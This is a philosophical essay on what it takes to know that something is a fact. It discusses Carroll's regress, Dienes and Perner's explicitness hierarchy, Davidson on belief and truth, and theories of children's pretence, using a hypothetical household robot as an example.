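Lewis Carroll described a similar regress for rules of inference in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). The Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but it does not accept that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks it to accept a further premise, that if the first two are true then the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise accepts this too and still won't draw the conclusion, so Achilles has to write down another premise, and then another.

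The usual lesson of Carroll's story is that a rule of inference cannot be just one more premise, because at some point the thinker has to infer. For the same reason, the program that stored "every human is mortal" as a statement also needed a rule to conclude that Socrates is mortal. In both Carroll's story and the argument about factuality, someone tries to replace something a thinker does with an additional thought.

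The parallel is not exact, because the Tortoise says that it accepts its premises but does not draw the conclusion, whereas a thinker who merely entertains "it is a fact that p" has not accepted anything yet. The difference is smaller if accepting a proposition consists partly in being ready to draw conclusions from it. One could then doubt that the Tortoise accepts Achilles' extra premise at all, since it has only said so.

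Stating a rule can be useful despite Carroll's story, because a thinker can question a statement but not a bare habit of inferring. Stating that something is a fact may be useful in the same way, even though the statement cannot replace accepting it as a fact.

### Currie's objection and the concession

In *Is factuality a matter of content?*, a commentary on Dienes and Perner's theory, the philosopher Gregory Currie (1999) objects to the level of their hierarchy that concerns factuality. He argues that the factual or fictional status of a thought or utterance cannot be part of its content, whether explicit or implicit. In a fairy tale, "It is a fact that a dragon lives under the hill" is as fictional as "A dragon lives under the hill". If the phrase "it is a fact that" could determine an utterance's status, a storyteller who used it would have stopped telling a story and made a false claim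 about a hill.

Perner and Dienes agree that only a functional distinction, not content alone, can capture whether something is factual or fictional. They attribute the misunderstanding to the order of their original article, which started from fully explicit human knowledge and took it apart. Their reply starts from simple systems and builds up. On this approach, making factuality explicit means giving the system an internal distinction that has the appropriate effects.

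The concession changed little in their account, because Dienes and Perner had already made the main point in a footnote to the original article. They wrote that representing the truth of a proposition does not replace the role of the knowledge box, which is to assert the proposition mentally. They also mentioned that Frege had struggled with the same problem.

The footnote also explains that a statement about factuality can let a system represent something without asserting it. For example, if a system has "Fb is not a fact" in its knowledge box, where Fb is their formula for "this is a cat", it represents Fb but asserts only that Fb is not a fact. The robot's record about the visitor's claim worked this way.

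One can grant all this and still treat "it is a fact that this is a cat" as a more explicit kind of knowledge than "this is a cat", because a representation's status in a system is different from a claim about that status. Currie's objection concerns the status a thought has, which no wording can give it. The objection leaves open that a system might also make such claims, and that a system which makes them knows something that other systems don't.

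### Does content already involve commitment?

Some philosophers deny that content and assertion can be separated as neatly as Frege and Geach supposed. They start from an old puzzle about what unites the parts of a proposition. Schmitz and Mras quote Russell's example from 1903, "A differs from B". Its parts are A, difference and B, but someone who merely lists these three things has not said that A differs from B. One popular answer is that a thinker joins them by an act of predication.

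Scott Soames holds that predication is neutral. We predicate redness of a thing even when we merely imagine it as red, and judging that it is red takes something more. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) adopts his view for the sake of argument when discussing a program called SmartCredit. On this view, explaining why the program's output means that someone named Lucie is high risk does not yet explain what makes the program treat that as true.

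Peter Hanks thinks that a neutral act of this kind is impossible. He argues that something can be true or false only if it takes a position on how things are, since otherwise it could not get them right or wrong. On his view, predication is therefore already a commitment. García-Carpintero's *Pretense, Cancellation, and the Act Theory of Propositions* quotes an example from Hanks in which Barack Obama enters a room, sees Hillary Clinton sitting in a chair and judges that she is sitting. Obama doesn't first contemplate the possibility and then endorse it.

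If Hanks is right, the first premise looks doubtful, because every content would involve acceptance. But he has to explain sentences like "a is F or b is G". Hanks (2019) accepts that a speaker who asserts this does not assert that a is F, even though on his theory the speaker predicates F of a. He explains this by saying that the "or" creates a context that cancels the commitment.

Several critics replied that this undoes Hanks's solution to Russell's puzzle. If commitment unifies a proposition, cancelling the commitment should destroy that unity. According to Schmitz and Mras, Hanks has since granted that the word "cancellation" may be misleading. He now says that a context such as a disjunction adds something to the predication and removes nothing from it. On this view, a predication in such a context differs only extrinsically from an ordinary one.

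Whether or not this answer saves his account of propositions, it supplies the premise the regress argument needs. If the same predication commits a thinker in one setting and not in another, the predication alone does not settle whether the thinker accepts anything. "It is a fact that a is F" can also occur after an "if", where, on Hanks's account, the context cancels the commitment too.

In *Varieties of cancellation*, Hanks responds by pointing out that Frege himself took assertion to be contained in the form of declarative sentences. Both halves of "If it rains, the streets get wet" have that form, and the speaker asserts neither, so even Frege must think that the conditional cancels something. This seems right about sentences, but whether it applies to a robot's memory is less clear, because an item there need not have a grammatical mood.

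François Recanati tries to keep part of the force inside the content. Schmitz and Mras explain that he borrows a distinction from the moral philosopher Richard Hare. The second half of "If it rains, the streets get wet" is in some sense assertoric, while the second half of "If it rains, close the door!" is imperative. Recanati thinks that this kind of force survives inside the conditional and can hold the proposition together. The second half lacks force in another sense, the speaker's own subscription to what the words express. An ironic speaker who echoes somebody else's claim also uses an assertoric sentence without subscribing to it. Hanks objects that cancelling contexts vary too much for any general theory of this sort, and that each needs its own explanation. But subscription is what matters for the regress, and on Recanati's view an assertoric form does not guarantee it.

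Schmitz, in *Force, content and the varieties of unity*, goes further and gives the signs of force a content of their own. He argues that speakers use mood, word order or intonation to present themselves as knowing what is the case or what to do. This content resembles a functional marker more than a belief about one, even though it might look like a statement of factuality, because Schmitz says that the speaker has only a sense of this position and need not be aware of it as a fact. He also holds that a further act, such as asking a question or forming a conditional, can take up an assertion and suspend the commitment, so even this content can occur without acceptance.

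García-Carpintero defends contents without force, but he suggests, as a concession to Hanks, that contents could not exist unless some assertoric acts represented them, much as a word could not have its meaning unless it occurred in some meaningful sentences. It doesn't follow that each occurrence of a content involves such an act. This seems the most sensible position, since a creature that never treated anything as a fact would probably have no contents to entertain.

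A more recent exchange concerns the same difficulty. Indrek Reiland has proposed that predication commits the thinker but that one can deal with Geach's point without cancellation. Ghalbi, in *Grasping a Proposition and Cancellation*, replies that people also represent things without committing themselves, and that Reiland will need some form of cancellation to account for this. Whichever of them is right, the theory has to allow for uncommitted representation.

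The dispute matters more for whether neutrality or commitment is the default. For Frege, a thinker starts with a neutral content and has to do something to accept it, whereas for Hanks, a thinker starts out committed unless something in the context prevents it. A mind that worked as Hanks describes would benefit more from marking its suppositions than from marking its facts, which is roughly how Cosmides and Tooby think the human mind works. In either kind of mind, a content counts as accepted because of what the system does with it.

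Functional role is therefore necessary for accepting anything, including that p is a fact, so no system could know that something is a fact merely by containing a statement to that effect. But the argument does not show that using p as true is sufficient for knowing that p is a fact. The robot that stored only "cup on table" and the later robot that also stored "*cup on table* is a fact" both needed tags with the right functional role, and the regress is no reason to think that the simpler robot knows what the other one knows. Anyone who thinks the simpler robot lacks nothing needs a separate argument, for instance that "it is a fact that p" means no more than p.

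## What it takes to know that something is a fact

Perner and Dienes need the simpler robot and the robot with the extra record to differ in what they know. Two arguments deny this. According to the first, knowing that something is a fact takes almost nothing beyond believing it, so the simpler robot already knows as much as the other. According to the second, a creature has no beliefs until it has a concept of truth and error, so the simpler robot doesn't even believe that the cup is on the table.

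### The case that it takes almost nothing

Frank Ramsey argued in *Facts and Propositions* (1927) that "It is true that Caesar was murdered" means no more than that Caesar was murdered, and he treated "It is a fact that he was murdered" the same way. People use these phrases for emphasis or style, or to show where a statement stands in an argument. If this redundancy theory is right, "cup on table" and "*cup on table* is a fact" have the same content, and the second robot has only stored the same thing twice.

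A follower of Ramsey can still distinguish minds that grasp factuality from minds that don't, by asking whether they can accept, deny and suppose the same proposition. Ramsey's theory also applies to "It is not a fact that the cup is on the shelf", which then means just that the cup isn't on the shelf. But a robot that stores this denial still has "cup on shelf" in memory without relying on it. Dienes and Perner could probably accept this way of distinguishing minds, since their test for explicitness requires contrasting states but no particular word.

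Ramsey also saw that it is harder to avoid the word "true" when explaining a sentence like "He is always right". The speaker doesn't list the propositions this sentence is about, and the natural way to spell it out is "Whatever he says is true". To record that most of what the visitor says is not a fact, the robot would need something similar.

Nichols and Uller (1999), in *Explicit factuality and comparative evidence*, raise a related problem for psychologists. Dienes and Perner had suggested that certain kinds of vision and memory depend on explicit representations of factuality. Testing this requires an independent way to tell when a person has such a representation. Nichols and Uller point out that this is hard to tell in people, because they typically believe "tacitly" that each of their beliefs is a fact. A tacit belief is, roughly, one that a person has never stored but would agree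 to at once, such as that the Moon is bigger than a teapot. Anyone who believes that Vienna is in Austria will also agree that this is a fact. The rule that adds "it is a fact that p" to every p a person believes would produce this answer whether or not the person had marked the belief as a fact before being asked.

Perner and Dienes call this rule useless in a mind with only facts and goals, and dangerous in one that also contains fictions. The danger comes from propositions without a marker, which they claim occur in human minds. Suppose that "the café has closed" comes to someone's mind. It counts as factuality-implicit knowledge if it comes from seeing the notice on the door, but it is not knowledge if it comes from a dream. The rule would classify it as a fact in both cases.

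This explains why a mind might benefit from being able to label things as facts, but it does not give Nichols and Uller their criterion. To apply it, an experimenter would already have to know whether the mind has markers for fact and fiction, and whether a particular proposition has one.

The danger is also less clear than Perner and Dienes suggest, because the rule is about what the thinker *believes*. If the person doesn't rely on the stray thought about the café, it isn't a belief in the functional sense and the rule shouldn't apply to it. If the person does rely on it, they already risked a wasted evening before applying the rule. The label makes matters worse only by removing a reason to check. So the rule is dangerous mainly in a mind that applies it to any content in memory, regardless of how the mind uses that content.

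The lack of a criterion shows in what both sides write about animals. Nichols and Uller presume that monkeys cannot represent factuality explicitly, yet many of the findings that separate implicit from explicit processes in people also hold for monkeys. For memory, Perner and Dienes answer that the hippocampus, which creates new memories, does different things in people and animals. In animals it stores one-off combinations of features that the animal can use flexibly, but they know of no evidence that these memories "declare" anything to be so. They think that in people it does produce memories that do this. For vision they leave two options open, one of which is that monkeys can represent factuality explicitly after all. They add that the rarity of pretend play in apes would not rule this out, because apes may see no point in pretending. Each of these answers may be right, but a theory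 that is compatible with either possibility needs a way to find out whether monkeys can represent factuality explicitly.

### Five tests, and how far a marker would get

Several abilities seem to require a mind to separate a proposition from the question of whether it is a fact. Each ability can serve as a test of this if one also asks how much of the ability a functional marker alone could produce.

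One such ability is withholding judgement. Glauer and Hildebrandt (2020) point out in *No facts without perspectives* that one can understand a statement without having any belief about whether it is true, and without being able to find out. To test this ability, the experimenter gives the subject a proposition with no evidence for or against it. The subject passes if it uses neither the proposition nor its denial as information but keeps the question open, for instance by looking for evidence.

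A tag that blocks an item from the planner would produce the abstention, and a routine that inspects items with this tag would produce the looking. Opting out of a decision is weaker evidence still. The commentators Mercado and Murray mention dolphins that choose to escape from conditions of uncertainty, and Perner and Dienes answer that uncertainty may just have unpleasant physiological effects on the dolphin. A subject would provide stronger evidence by drawing a conclusion from the fact that the question is open, such as that it would be premature to tell anybody else the answer.

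The experimenter can also tell the subject something it knows to be false, such as the wrong location of an object. If the subject doesn't act on the claim, the experimenter has to check that the subject hasn't simply forgotten it. A "rejected" tag could explain why the subject remembers the claim without acting on it, but it would not explain how the subject infers from the claim's falsity that whoever made the claim was mistaken and that someone else who heard it will look in the wrong place.

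In a test of supposing, the subject has to work out what would follow if p were true, without acting on the result. A system could do this by copying p into a separate workspace, giving p and everything derived from it the same tag, and clearing the workspace afterwards. Perner and Dienes accept that a mind could switch into a different mode like this without believing that it had done so.

What the subject keeps afterwards is more informative. It may keep the belief "if p, then q", which contains p without the subject accepting p. But the workspace might have left behind only a specialised rule that adds q whenever p turns up, like the program's rule about humans and mortality. A subject that has the conditional itself can also reason from the falsity of q to the falsity of p.

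The program with the specialised rule could not contest an inference that it had already made. An experimenter can test for this ability by letting the subject infer q from p, then discrediting p without mentioning q. Suppose the robot hears that the cup is on the shelf, concludes that the table is free, and starts to lay it for dinner. When it learns that the visitor was looking at the wrong shelf, it should give up the conclusion about the table and leave unrelated conclusions alone. A program with markers can do this fairly well by linking each conclusion to its premises and deleting everything that depended on a discredited premise. But deleting a conclusion is not quite the same as contesting it, because a subject that contests "the table is free" can keep it as a hypothesis, compare it with other evidence, and perhaps accept it again for a better reason.

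Perner and Dienes suggest an experiment to find out whether an animal represents its own uncertainty. The experimenter trains the animal to press different levers for events that occur with different long-run probabilities, then sees whether it transfers these responses to single events. If it does, the presses serve as confidence ratings, and researchers use a similar method with children. The animal might instead be rating how likely the event is, without thinking about itself, but that would be good enough for the question of factuality.

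A graded marker could still explain the transfer. Frequent events may leave stronger traces in memory, and the animal may have learned which lever goes with which strength. To rule this out, the experimenter needs cases where the strength of the trace doesn't match the likelihood of the event, such as when an event the animal has experienced hundreds of times has recently stopped happening.

Passing any one of these tests is weak evidence, because an engineer who knew the test in advance could build a marker to pass it. Passing several together is stronger evidence. Suppose a subject learns that the visitor's claim was false and, without further training, gives up what it had inferred from the claim, trusts the visitor's next claim less, and can still suppose the original claim for the sake of argument. Five separate markers could imitate this only if something kept them consistent with each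 other. If a state kept them consistent for each proposition, and the subject could also reason from that state, there would be good reason to think its function is to indicate whether the proposition is a fact.

This is roughly the criterion that Nichols and Uller wanted. It doesn't require language, and it avoids asking the subject "Is that a fact?", which would invite them to apply the rule on the spot. But it is entirely a criterion of use, so those who think that functional role is all there is can accept it. They only have to give up the claim that using p as true is enough for knowing that p is a fact.

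### Davidson's argument that belief requires the concept of truth

The American philosopher Donald Davidson, in *Rational Animals*, an essay from 1982, sets the requirement much higher. A creature without the concept of truth would, on his view, fail to know that anything is a fact and would also fail to believe anything. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A creature that has any propositional attitudes, such as hopes or fears, has beliefs.
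2. A creature has beliefs only if it has the concept of belief.
3. Having the concept of belief requires a grasp of objective truth, because a belief is something that can be false however firmly somebody holds it.
4. Only a creature with language can grasp objective truth.
5. So only a creature with language has propositional attitudes.

Davidson bases the first premise on the idea that attitudes come in networks. He discusses Norman Malcolm's example of a dog chasing a cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and goes up a maple, but the dog misses the swerve and barks up the oak. We naturally say that the dog thinks the cat is in the oak. Davidson argues that for this thought to be about a *tree*, the dog would need many general beliefs, such as that trees grow and that they burn. He doubts that anything the dog does could show that it has them.

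The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which Davidson supports by appeal to surprise. In his example, he believes there is a coin in his pocket, then empties the pocket and finds none. Davidson thinks that to be surprised, he must notice the contrast between what he believed and what he now finds, not just have one belief and then another. Noticing this contrast involves believing that his earlier belief was false. A creature without such a belief could be startled but not surprised. He then claims that anyone with a stock of beliefs must be open to this kind of surprise.

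The third premise specifies what noticing the contrast involves, and in later essays Davidson applied the same standard to concepts. To have the concept of a cat, a creature must not only respond to cats differently from everything else but also understand that it could mistake something else for a cat. Neither the animal-recognising device nor the player of the naming game would meet this standard.

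The fourth premise introduces language. Davidson thought that people get the idea of an objective world from communicating, since two speakers who understand each other must take themselves to be talking about the same things. He called the underlying situation triangulation, which Verheggen, in *Donald Davidson*, describes as a creature interacting at once with another creature and with the world they share. When the two react differently to something, it becomes possible to think that one of them has got it wrong. Davidson argued that communication is sufficient for grasping objective truth. He admitted that he didn't know how to show that it is necessary, though he could see no other way to grasp objective truth.

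Davidson's view doesn't fit Dienes and Perner's order of explicitness, because he holds that a creature can't have thoughts unless it understands truth and error.

### Animals, infants and the possibility of error

In *Davidson on Believers* (2015), the philosopher Adina Roskies gives the most careful critique of the argument. She grants that animals have no language and asks what "the concept of belief" means. On the most demanding reading, it is what psychologists measure with false-belief tasks. In these tasks, a child sees someone put an object in a box and leave, then sees someone else move it, and has to predict where the first person will look. Children begin to succeed at about four or five. If belief required this concept, three-year-olds would have no beliefs, even though they talk about where things are and what is going on.

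A weaker requirement is some sense that the world is a certain way regardless of how it seems. The second premise then looks more plausible, but the fourth looks less plausible, because it is no longer obvious that a creature would need language to have this sense.

The ability to attribute some kind of mental state to others lies between these. Rakoczy and Proft (2022) write that many studies have found evidence that great apes track what others see and are informed about, but they find the evidence that apes track beliefs unconvincing. Pierre Jacob, in *How relevant to the psychology of mindreading is knowledge-first epistemology?* (Cognition and Culture), sees some evidence that apes track false beliefs, but none that monkeys do. Either assessment casts doubt on the fourth premise, because apes don't speak. Roskies concludes that the premises are all true only if "concept of belief" changes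 meaning between them, in which case the conclusion doesn't follow.

She also thinks that Davidson's own method should have led him to a different conclusion. On his theory, a creature has the attitudes that the most coherent interpretation of its behaviour ascribes to it. He would not deny beliefs to a person who stays silent, so he needs a special reason to ignore what animals do. Roskies cites studies of foraging in which animals' choices are close to optimal by the standards of decision theory. These studies give limited support, because natural selection can produce excellent habits in creatures that have no separate beliefs and desires, like Millikan's hen and her chicks. The rats that stopped pressing the lever after the food lost its appeal are better evidence, since they had to combine old information with a new attitude.

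The main weakness of the argument, it seems to me, is that a creature can be in error without having any idea of error, as the dog at the oak illustrates.

The dog is plainly wrong about where the cat is. If the dog's state has the function of indicating the cat's location, that state misrepresents it, just as a cat detector misrepresents what is there when a skunk sets it off. But the dog may then catch the cat's scent, run to the maple and bark there without thinking that its earlier view was false.

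Davidson's argument needs surprise to get from the claim that beliefs can be false to the claim that believers know this. Yet an animal or a robot can respond to a mismatch without this knowledge. When the household robot's camera registers an empty table, the robot replaces "cup on table" and keeps no trace of it, so it no longer has an item that it could represent as false. Even if Davidson refused to call the robot's item or the dog's state a belief, both would still carry information, combine with goals and sometimes be wrong, and psychologists would need some other word for them.

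Davidson's account of surprise works better as a description of knowing that something is a fact than of belief in general. A person who finds the pocket empty and thinks "So it wasn't true that I had a coin" has the proposition about the coin in mind, rejects it, and can ask where the coin went. Someone who can do this knows more than someone who merely stops reaching for the coin. If so, Davidson identified a real requirement but applied it too broadly, and he did not prove that only speakers can meet it.

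### Referring to facts without an explicit understanding of factuality

In their *Synthese* paper, Glauer and Hildebrandt defend a view similar to Davidson's but milder. They argue against a later theory by Perner and the philosopher Johannes Roessler about how young children explain what people do. Suppose someone goes to a box to get a toy. According to Perner and Roessler, a three-year-old explains this by the fact that the toy is in the box, and doesn't yet consider what the person believes. Children would then understand facts before they understand perspectives on facts, which Glauer and Hildebrandt argue is impossible.

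They begin by distinguishing two senses of "referring to a fact". A thermostat refers to the fact that a room is at 35 °C only in the sense that it flicks a switch when the room is that warm. This describes the thermostat in our terms and leaves open how the thermostat itself divides up the world. They call this reference *de re*. Reference *de dicto* requires the creature itself to think in terms of objects that have properties, and of propositions that may be true or false. They argue that only reference *de dicto* can explain how a child understands an action.

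On this account, knowing that something is a fact does not require an explicit understanding of factuality. A child could follow the rules for thinking about facts without representing those rules, just as people follow many grammatical rules that they could not state. The child does need an implicit understanding, which shows in its behavior.

Glauer and Hildebrandt analyse the sentence "This apple over here is green". To understand it, one has to know what would be the case if it were true, and one can know this without taking it to be true. So one must be able to distinguish a state of affairs, which may or may not obtain, from a fact. One must also understand that what is "here" for oneself is "there" for somebody across the room, and that if the apple is green, it is green from over there too. They conclude that someone who can consider whether the sentence is true from another person's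 position, and who knows that it might be false, understands that the other person might be mistaken. False-belief tasks measure this understanding, so on this argument children who fail them would not understand facts either.

The first half of this argument is convincing and matches what Perner and Dienes already required. A mind that cannot separate "p" from "p is so" has no use for the idea of a fact. Part of the apparent disagreement comes from the word "implicit". For Glauer and Hildebrandt, a child who reliably tells facts from non-facts but can't state the difference understands factuality implicitly. By Dienes and Perner's test, the same child may represent factuality explicitly, provided some internal state has the function of marking the difference. Neither side requires the child to be able to talk about the difference.

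The second half is weaker, because someone can consider whether p is true from the standpoint of another place without considering that anyone there thinks that p. A child can wonder whether the toy is really in the box, and even imagine looking into the box from the other side, without supposing that anybody over there has an opinion about it. Speakers may well have to take account of other people's positions to follow the rules for "here" and "there". But Glauer and Hildebrandt say that reference to facts need not depend on language, so it is unclear why a creature that only thinks about facts would have to master rules for talking about them.

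Peters (2022), in *Objectivity, perceptual constancy, and teleology in young children*, defends the claim that three-year-olds can represent the world objectively against a similar objection. He draws on perceptual constancy, the ability to keep seeing a plate as round, or a departing car as the same size, while the image on the retina changes. A visual system with this ability separates how things are from how they currently look, without any concept of objectivity. That is a good reason to credit young children, and many animals, with representations of an objective world, but it is not yet a reason to credit them with knowing that anything is a fact. A visual system can represent a plate as round from every angle and still be unable to suppose that the plate is square.

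## Pretence: is a separate way of using a thought enough?

Between about 18 and 24 months, most children begin to pretend, which a visual system cannot do. They see that a cup is empty and pretend that it contains tea, or they hold a banana to one ear and say hello to Daddy. The child with the banana has the thought "this is a telephone" and in some way acts on it, but she must not come to believe that bananas are telephones.

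Leslie (1987), in *Pretense and Representation*, asked how children avoid this. Suppose a child pretends that a shell is a cup by linking her symbol for cups to the shell. If the symbol is linked to the shell in the same way as it is to real cups, it now means "cup or shell". She can then no longer pretend that the shell is a cup, because she already counts it as one. Leslie calls this representational abuse. It would also disrupt the child's reasoning. If she treated "this empty cup contains tea" as ordinary information, she could no longer infer that an empty cup has nothing in it.

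In Leslie's solution, the child sees the banana and represents "this is a banana". Her mind then copies this representation and puts the copy in something like quotation marks, which cut it off from its usual consequences. Leslie calls this decoupling. The child still uses the original to know what she is holding, while the copy can change to "this banana is a telephone" without affecting what she believes about bananas. The copy still refers to this banana, so she knows which object to talk into.

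She can also use her ordinary knowledge to reason with the copy. If she pretends that a cup contains tea and turns it over, she can work out from what she knows about liquids that the tea pours out and wets the table. Leslie adds the restriction that whatever she infers from a decoupled representation is also decoupled, so the table is wet only in the game.

In *A Cognitive Theory of Pretense*, Nichols and Stich describe how Leslie tested this kind of reasoning. He and a child pretended to fill two toy cups at a tea party. Then he turned one cup upside down, shook it, put it back and asked which cup was full and which was empty. Both had been empty all along, but two-year-olds pointed to the cup he had turned over as the empty one.

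The quotation marks are a functional marker, like the third tag that would have kept the visitor's claim out of the household robot's plans. But Leslie thinks that pretending also takes a concept, which he writes as PRETEND, so that the child at the tea party represents "I PRETEND 'this empty cup contains tea'". The marks only stop her from relying on there being tea, while PRETEND is part of what she represents about the situation. Leslie and his critics disagree mainly about whether children need this concept to pretend.

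### Two senses of "metarepresentation"

Leslie called these structures metarepresentations, and Perner objected to the word. In its strict sense, a metarepresentation represents the relation between a representation and what it represents. Someone who understands that a photograph shows a street and might show it wrongly has a metarepresentation in this sense. Dienes and Perner distinguish this from a looser sense, in which a metarepresentation is anything that modifies a representation's status. Quotation marks in a child's mind are metarepresentational in the loose sense even if she has no concept of a representation.

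Friedman and Leslie (2007), in *The conceptual underpinnings of pretense*, see no reason to accept the strict definition. They say that a child with the concept PRETEND represents pretending as pretending, even if she doesn't know that pretending is a mental state. Similarly, a child can recognise dogs before she knows that they are mammals.

The choice of sense matters because the strict sense would set too high a standard for knowing that something is not a fact. To know that the banana isn't really a telephone, a child has to separate what is true from what is true only in the game, but she doesn't have to understand how thoughts represent things. Dienes and Perner use the loose sense for the markers in their own theory, so they and Leslie agree that children mark some contents as not to be taken as true. They disagree with him about how much a young child understands about the mind.

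### The possible-world box

Nichols and Stich accept Leslie's decoupling but reject the claim that every pretender needs the concept PRETEND. In their theory, the mind has a workspace called the possible-world box, alongside the boxes for beliefs and desires. It holds descriptions of how things would be on some assumption, which the person need neither believe nor want to be true. A tea party would go like this:

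1. The child or her partner supplies an initial premise, "We are having a tea party", and her mind puts it in the possible-world box.
2. Her beliefs become available there as well, because hardly anything follows from the premise alone.
3. A mechanism that Nichols and Stich call the UpDater changes or removes whatever conflicts with the premise, such as the belief that there is no tea.
4. Her ordinary powers of inference work on what is left and add, for example, that an upturned cup is now empty. A further mechanism makes the choices that inference leaves open, such as who wants milk.
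5. She forms beliefs about what would happen if the premise were true, for example that she would lift the cup to her lips.
6. She wants to behave in a way similar to what the box describes. This is an ordinary desire, and together with the beliefs from step 5 it makes her lift the empty cup.

The UpDater does the same job outside pretence. A father who believes his baby is asleep hears her teddy bear hit the floor, followed by giggling, and at once revises several beliefs. Nichols and Stich admit that nobody knows how minds do this so quickly. But minds evidently do it, so they can assume this ability in their theory without explaining it.

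The last step explains why people who pretend to be a train shuffle about and say "chugga chugga". Trains don't want anything, so the pretenders can't be acting on a train's desires. They want to do something similar to what a train does, and how similar depends on what else they want. Nichols and Stich asked a few college students to pretend that they were home alone and heard a suspicious noise in the basement. One of them touched 9-1-1 on a telephone without pressing the buttons. The students said they never confused the game with reality. Nichols and Stich used these sessions to collect examples, not as a controlled experiment, and we can't infer much about toddlers from what students report.

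If the theory is right, a functional distinction is enough for most of what pretence requires. The child doesn't believe that the banana is a telephone, because that thought never enters her belief box, and she needs no further thought to keep it out. Nichols and Stich regard Leslie's quotation marks as another notation for the same distinction, since both give pretend thoughts a different function from beliefs.

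Nichols and Stich also respond to Leslie's point that pretending resembles sentences about mental states. "John believes the cat is white" can be true whatever the cat's colour, and a child can pretend that a cup is empty whether or not it is. They reply that the resemblance exists because pretending, like believing and wanting, is itself an attitude to a proposition. If the resemblance were a reason to put PRETEND into every pretender's thoughts, it would be an equally good reason to put BELIEVE into every believer's, and by the same reasoning no creature could want a drink without having the concept of desire.

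### What separates imagining from believing

Gregory Currie and the philosopher Ian Ravenscroft also explain imagination by its function. In *Recreative Minds* (2002) they argue that imagination recreates other mental states, including belief. A belief-like imagining leads to many of the same inferences and feelings as the belief would. Currie had earlier used the example of imagining a tiger about to attack, which keeps the belief's connection to the sensations of fear but not its connection to behaviour.

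Currie and Ravenscroft add imaginings that resemble desires, such as a theatregoer's wish that Desdemona should live. Nichols and Stich had already objected to the imaginary desires in Currie's earlier work. A child with an imaginary desire to eat pie and an imaginary belief that a lump of mud is a pie ought to eat the mud, but children hardly ever do. This is a good objection to the view that imaginary desires cause pretend actions in the same way that real desires cause real actions. It is less effective against the theatre example, because the theatregoer doesn't climb onto the stage but does seem to want something.

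The philosopher David Velleman raised a more basic difficulty in *On the Aim of Belief* (2000). We treat a proposition as true when we imagine it, just as we do when we believe it. A child pretending that something is a telephone draws conclusions from "this is a telephone" and acts accordingly while the game lasts. Velleman even thinks that a child who plays at being an elephant can act directly from what she imagines, without first forming a belief about elephants and a desire to resemble one. So treating a proposition as true is not enough to make a state a belief.

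Velleman himself suggests that the difference lies in what the state is for. Someone who believes a proposition, or the part of their mind that governs belief, aims to accept only what is true and corrects the belief accordingly, whereas someone who imagines it accepts it whether or not it is true. The child can see the peel, but she keeps pretending that the banana is a telephone.

This is a problem for anyone who defines the belief box as the representations that a system uses as true, without saying more about that use. It isn't a problem for functional role in general, which includes a state's causes as well as its effects. A defender of functional role can say that evidence controls what enters and leaves the belief box, while a premise enters the possible-world box by choice. The child doesn't have to think about truth for this to happen. The father who heard the giggling corrected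 his belief about the baby without thinking about his beliefs.

### Does a pretender have to know that she is pretending?

Perner and Dienes accept that a child could in principle switch into a pretend mode without knowing it, but they doubt that children's pretence works this way. They think the distinction between fact and fiction is declarative from the start, because the child marks it inside her belief box. They give several reasons for this view, but none is conclusive.

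One objection is that a separate box doesn't explain how a child knows *what* she is pretending. Dienes and Perner argue that to know this, she must have the pretend content in her knowledge box, with a marker that keeps her from taking it as true. Nichols and Stich can reply that she has two representations. Someone who is thirsty has "I drink some water" in the desire box, and may also have "I want to drink some water" in the belief box. Likewise, an older child has "this cup contains tea" in the possible-world box and "I am pretending that this cup contains tea" in the belief box. The first guides her play and the second lets her report it. A toddler might have only the first.

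Evidence suggests that children have the second kind quite early. Nichols and Stich cite an experiment by Alison Gopnik and Virginia Slaughter, who asked three- and four-year-olds about their own earlier states of mind. All the children could say what they had been pretending, although most of the three-year-olds could not say what they had wrongly believed. But three-year-olds have been pretending for a year or more, so the experiment doesn't settle what a child knows when she starts to pretend.

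Nichols and Stich's theory gives Perner and Dienes some support. At step 5, the child forms a belief such as "If this were a telephone, I would talk into it". That belief is in her belief box, and it contains "this is a telephone" without committing her to it. So even on Nichols and Stich's account, a separate box isn't enough for acting out a pretence, because the child also needs beliefs that contain the pretend content without asserting it.

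This is still less than Perner and Dienes want, because the conditional leaves open whether the thing is a telephone. The child also believes that it is a banana, and an adult would combine the two beliefs and conclude that the telephone isn't real. A toddler might use each belief where she needs it and never draw that conclusion. She would then be like the robot before it stored records of what was and wasn't a fact, except that she could also think hypothetically.

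Perner and Dienes's second reason is that if pretence were just one more functional mode, it should be able to stay unconscious, as desires can. We often act automatically without being aware of our reasons, but we don't find ourselves pretending without being aware of it. They think the same is true of hypothetical reasoning.

The comparison may depend partly on what the word "pretend" means. A man who talks into a banana with no idea that he is pretending seems confused, and we probably wouldn't call this pretence. If so, the premise is true because of what the word means, and we can learn nothing from it about how the mind is built. Nichols and Stich can also explain why pretenders normally know that they are pretending. People pretend on purpose, and on Nichols and Stich's theory pretending starts from a desire to act out a scene. They hold that adults and older children typically know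 which desires are currently guiding their behaviour, which would include this one.

Unintended imagining would be a better test. Most people have reached the bottom of a page and noticed that they had been picturing an argument with a colleague for some time. Until then they didn't seem to have the thought "I am only imagining this", yet they didn't come to believe that the argument had taken place. It looks as if their minds kept the fantasy apart from their beliefs without registering that it was a fantasy. Perner and Dienes could answer that the daydreamer did mark the content as unreal but paid no attention to the marker. If so, introspection can't tell us whether the marker is there, and introspection was the evidence for their premise.

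They also appeal to the psychologist Jean Piaget, who noticed that young children give a "knowing smile" when they pretend. He took it as a sign that they are aware of pretending. Leslie agrees that pretending involves such awareness, but doesn't think a smile proves even that a child is pretending. A child who pushes a toy car and makes engine noises may only be doing what she has learned people do with toy cars, and she may smile and exaggerate her movements while she does it. She could also be smiling as a signal to the other player, or because she is having fun.

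### Pretending together

Children also join in other people's pretence. When a mother talks into a banana and hands it to her child, the child isn't confused and talks into it as well. Leslie thinks this is the best evidence that children have the concept PRETEND. A child can want things without recognising wants in other people, but according to Friedman and Leslie, no one has observed a stage at which children can pretend but can't yet recognise pretence in others.

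Some of the evidence comes from a drinking game. An experimenter pretends to fill two cups and drink from one, then invites the child to have a drink. Both cups are empty, so the child can choose the right one only by following the pretence. Friedman and Leslie report that children can do this by the age of two, and that children of 15 or 16 months have passed very simple versions. In one of these, Kristine Onishi, Renée Baillargeon and Leslie found that 15-month-olds looked longer when an actor pretended to pour a drink into one cup and then pretended to drink from the other. The looking times show that the infants expected something else, but not what they thought the actor was doing.

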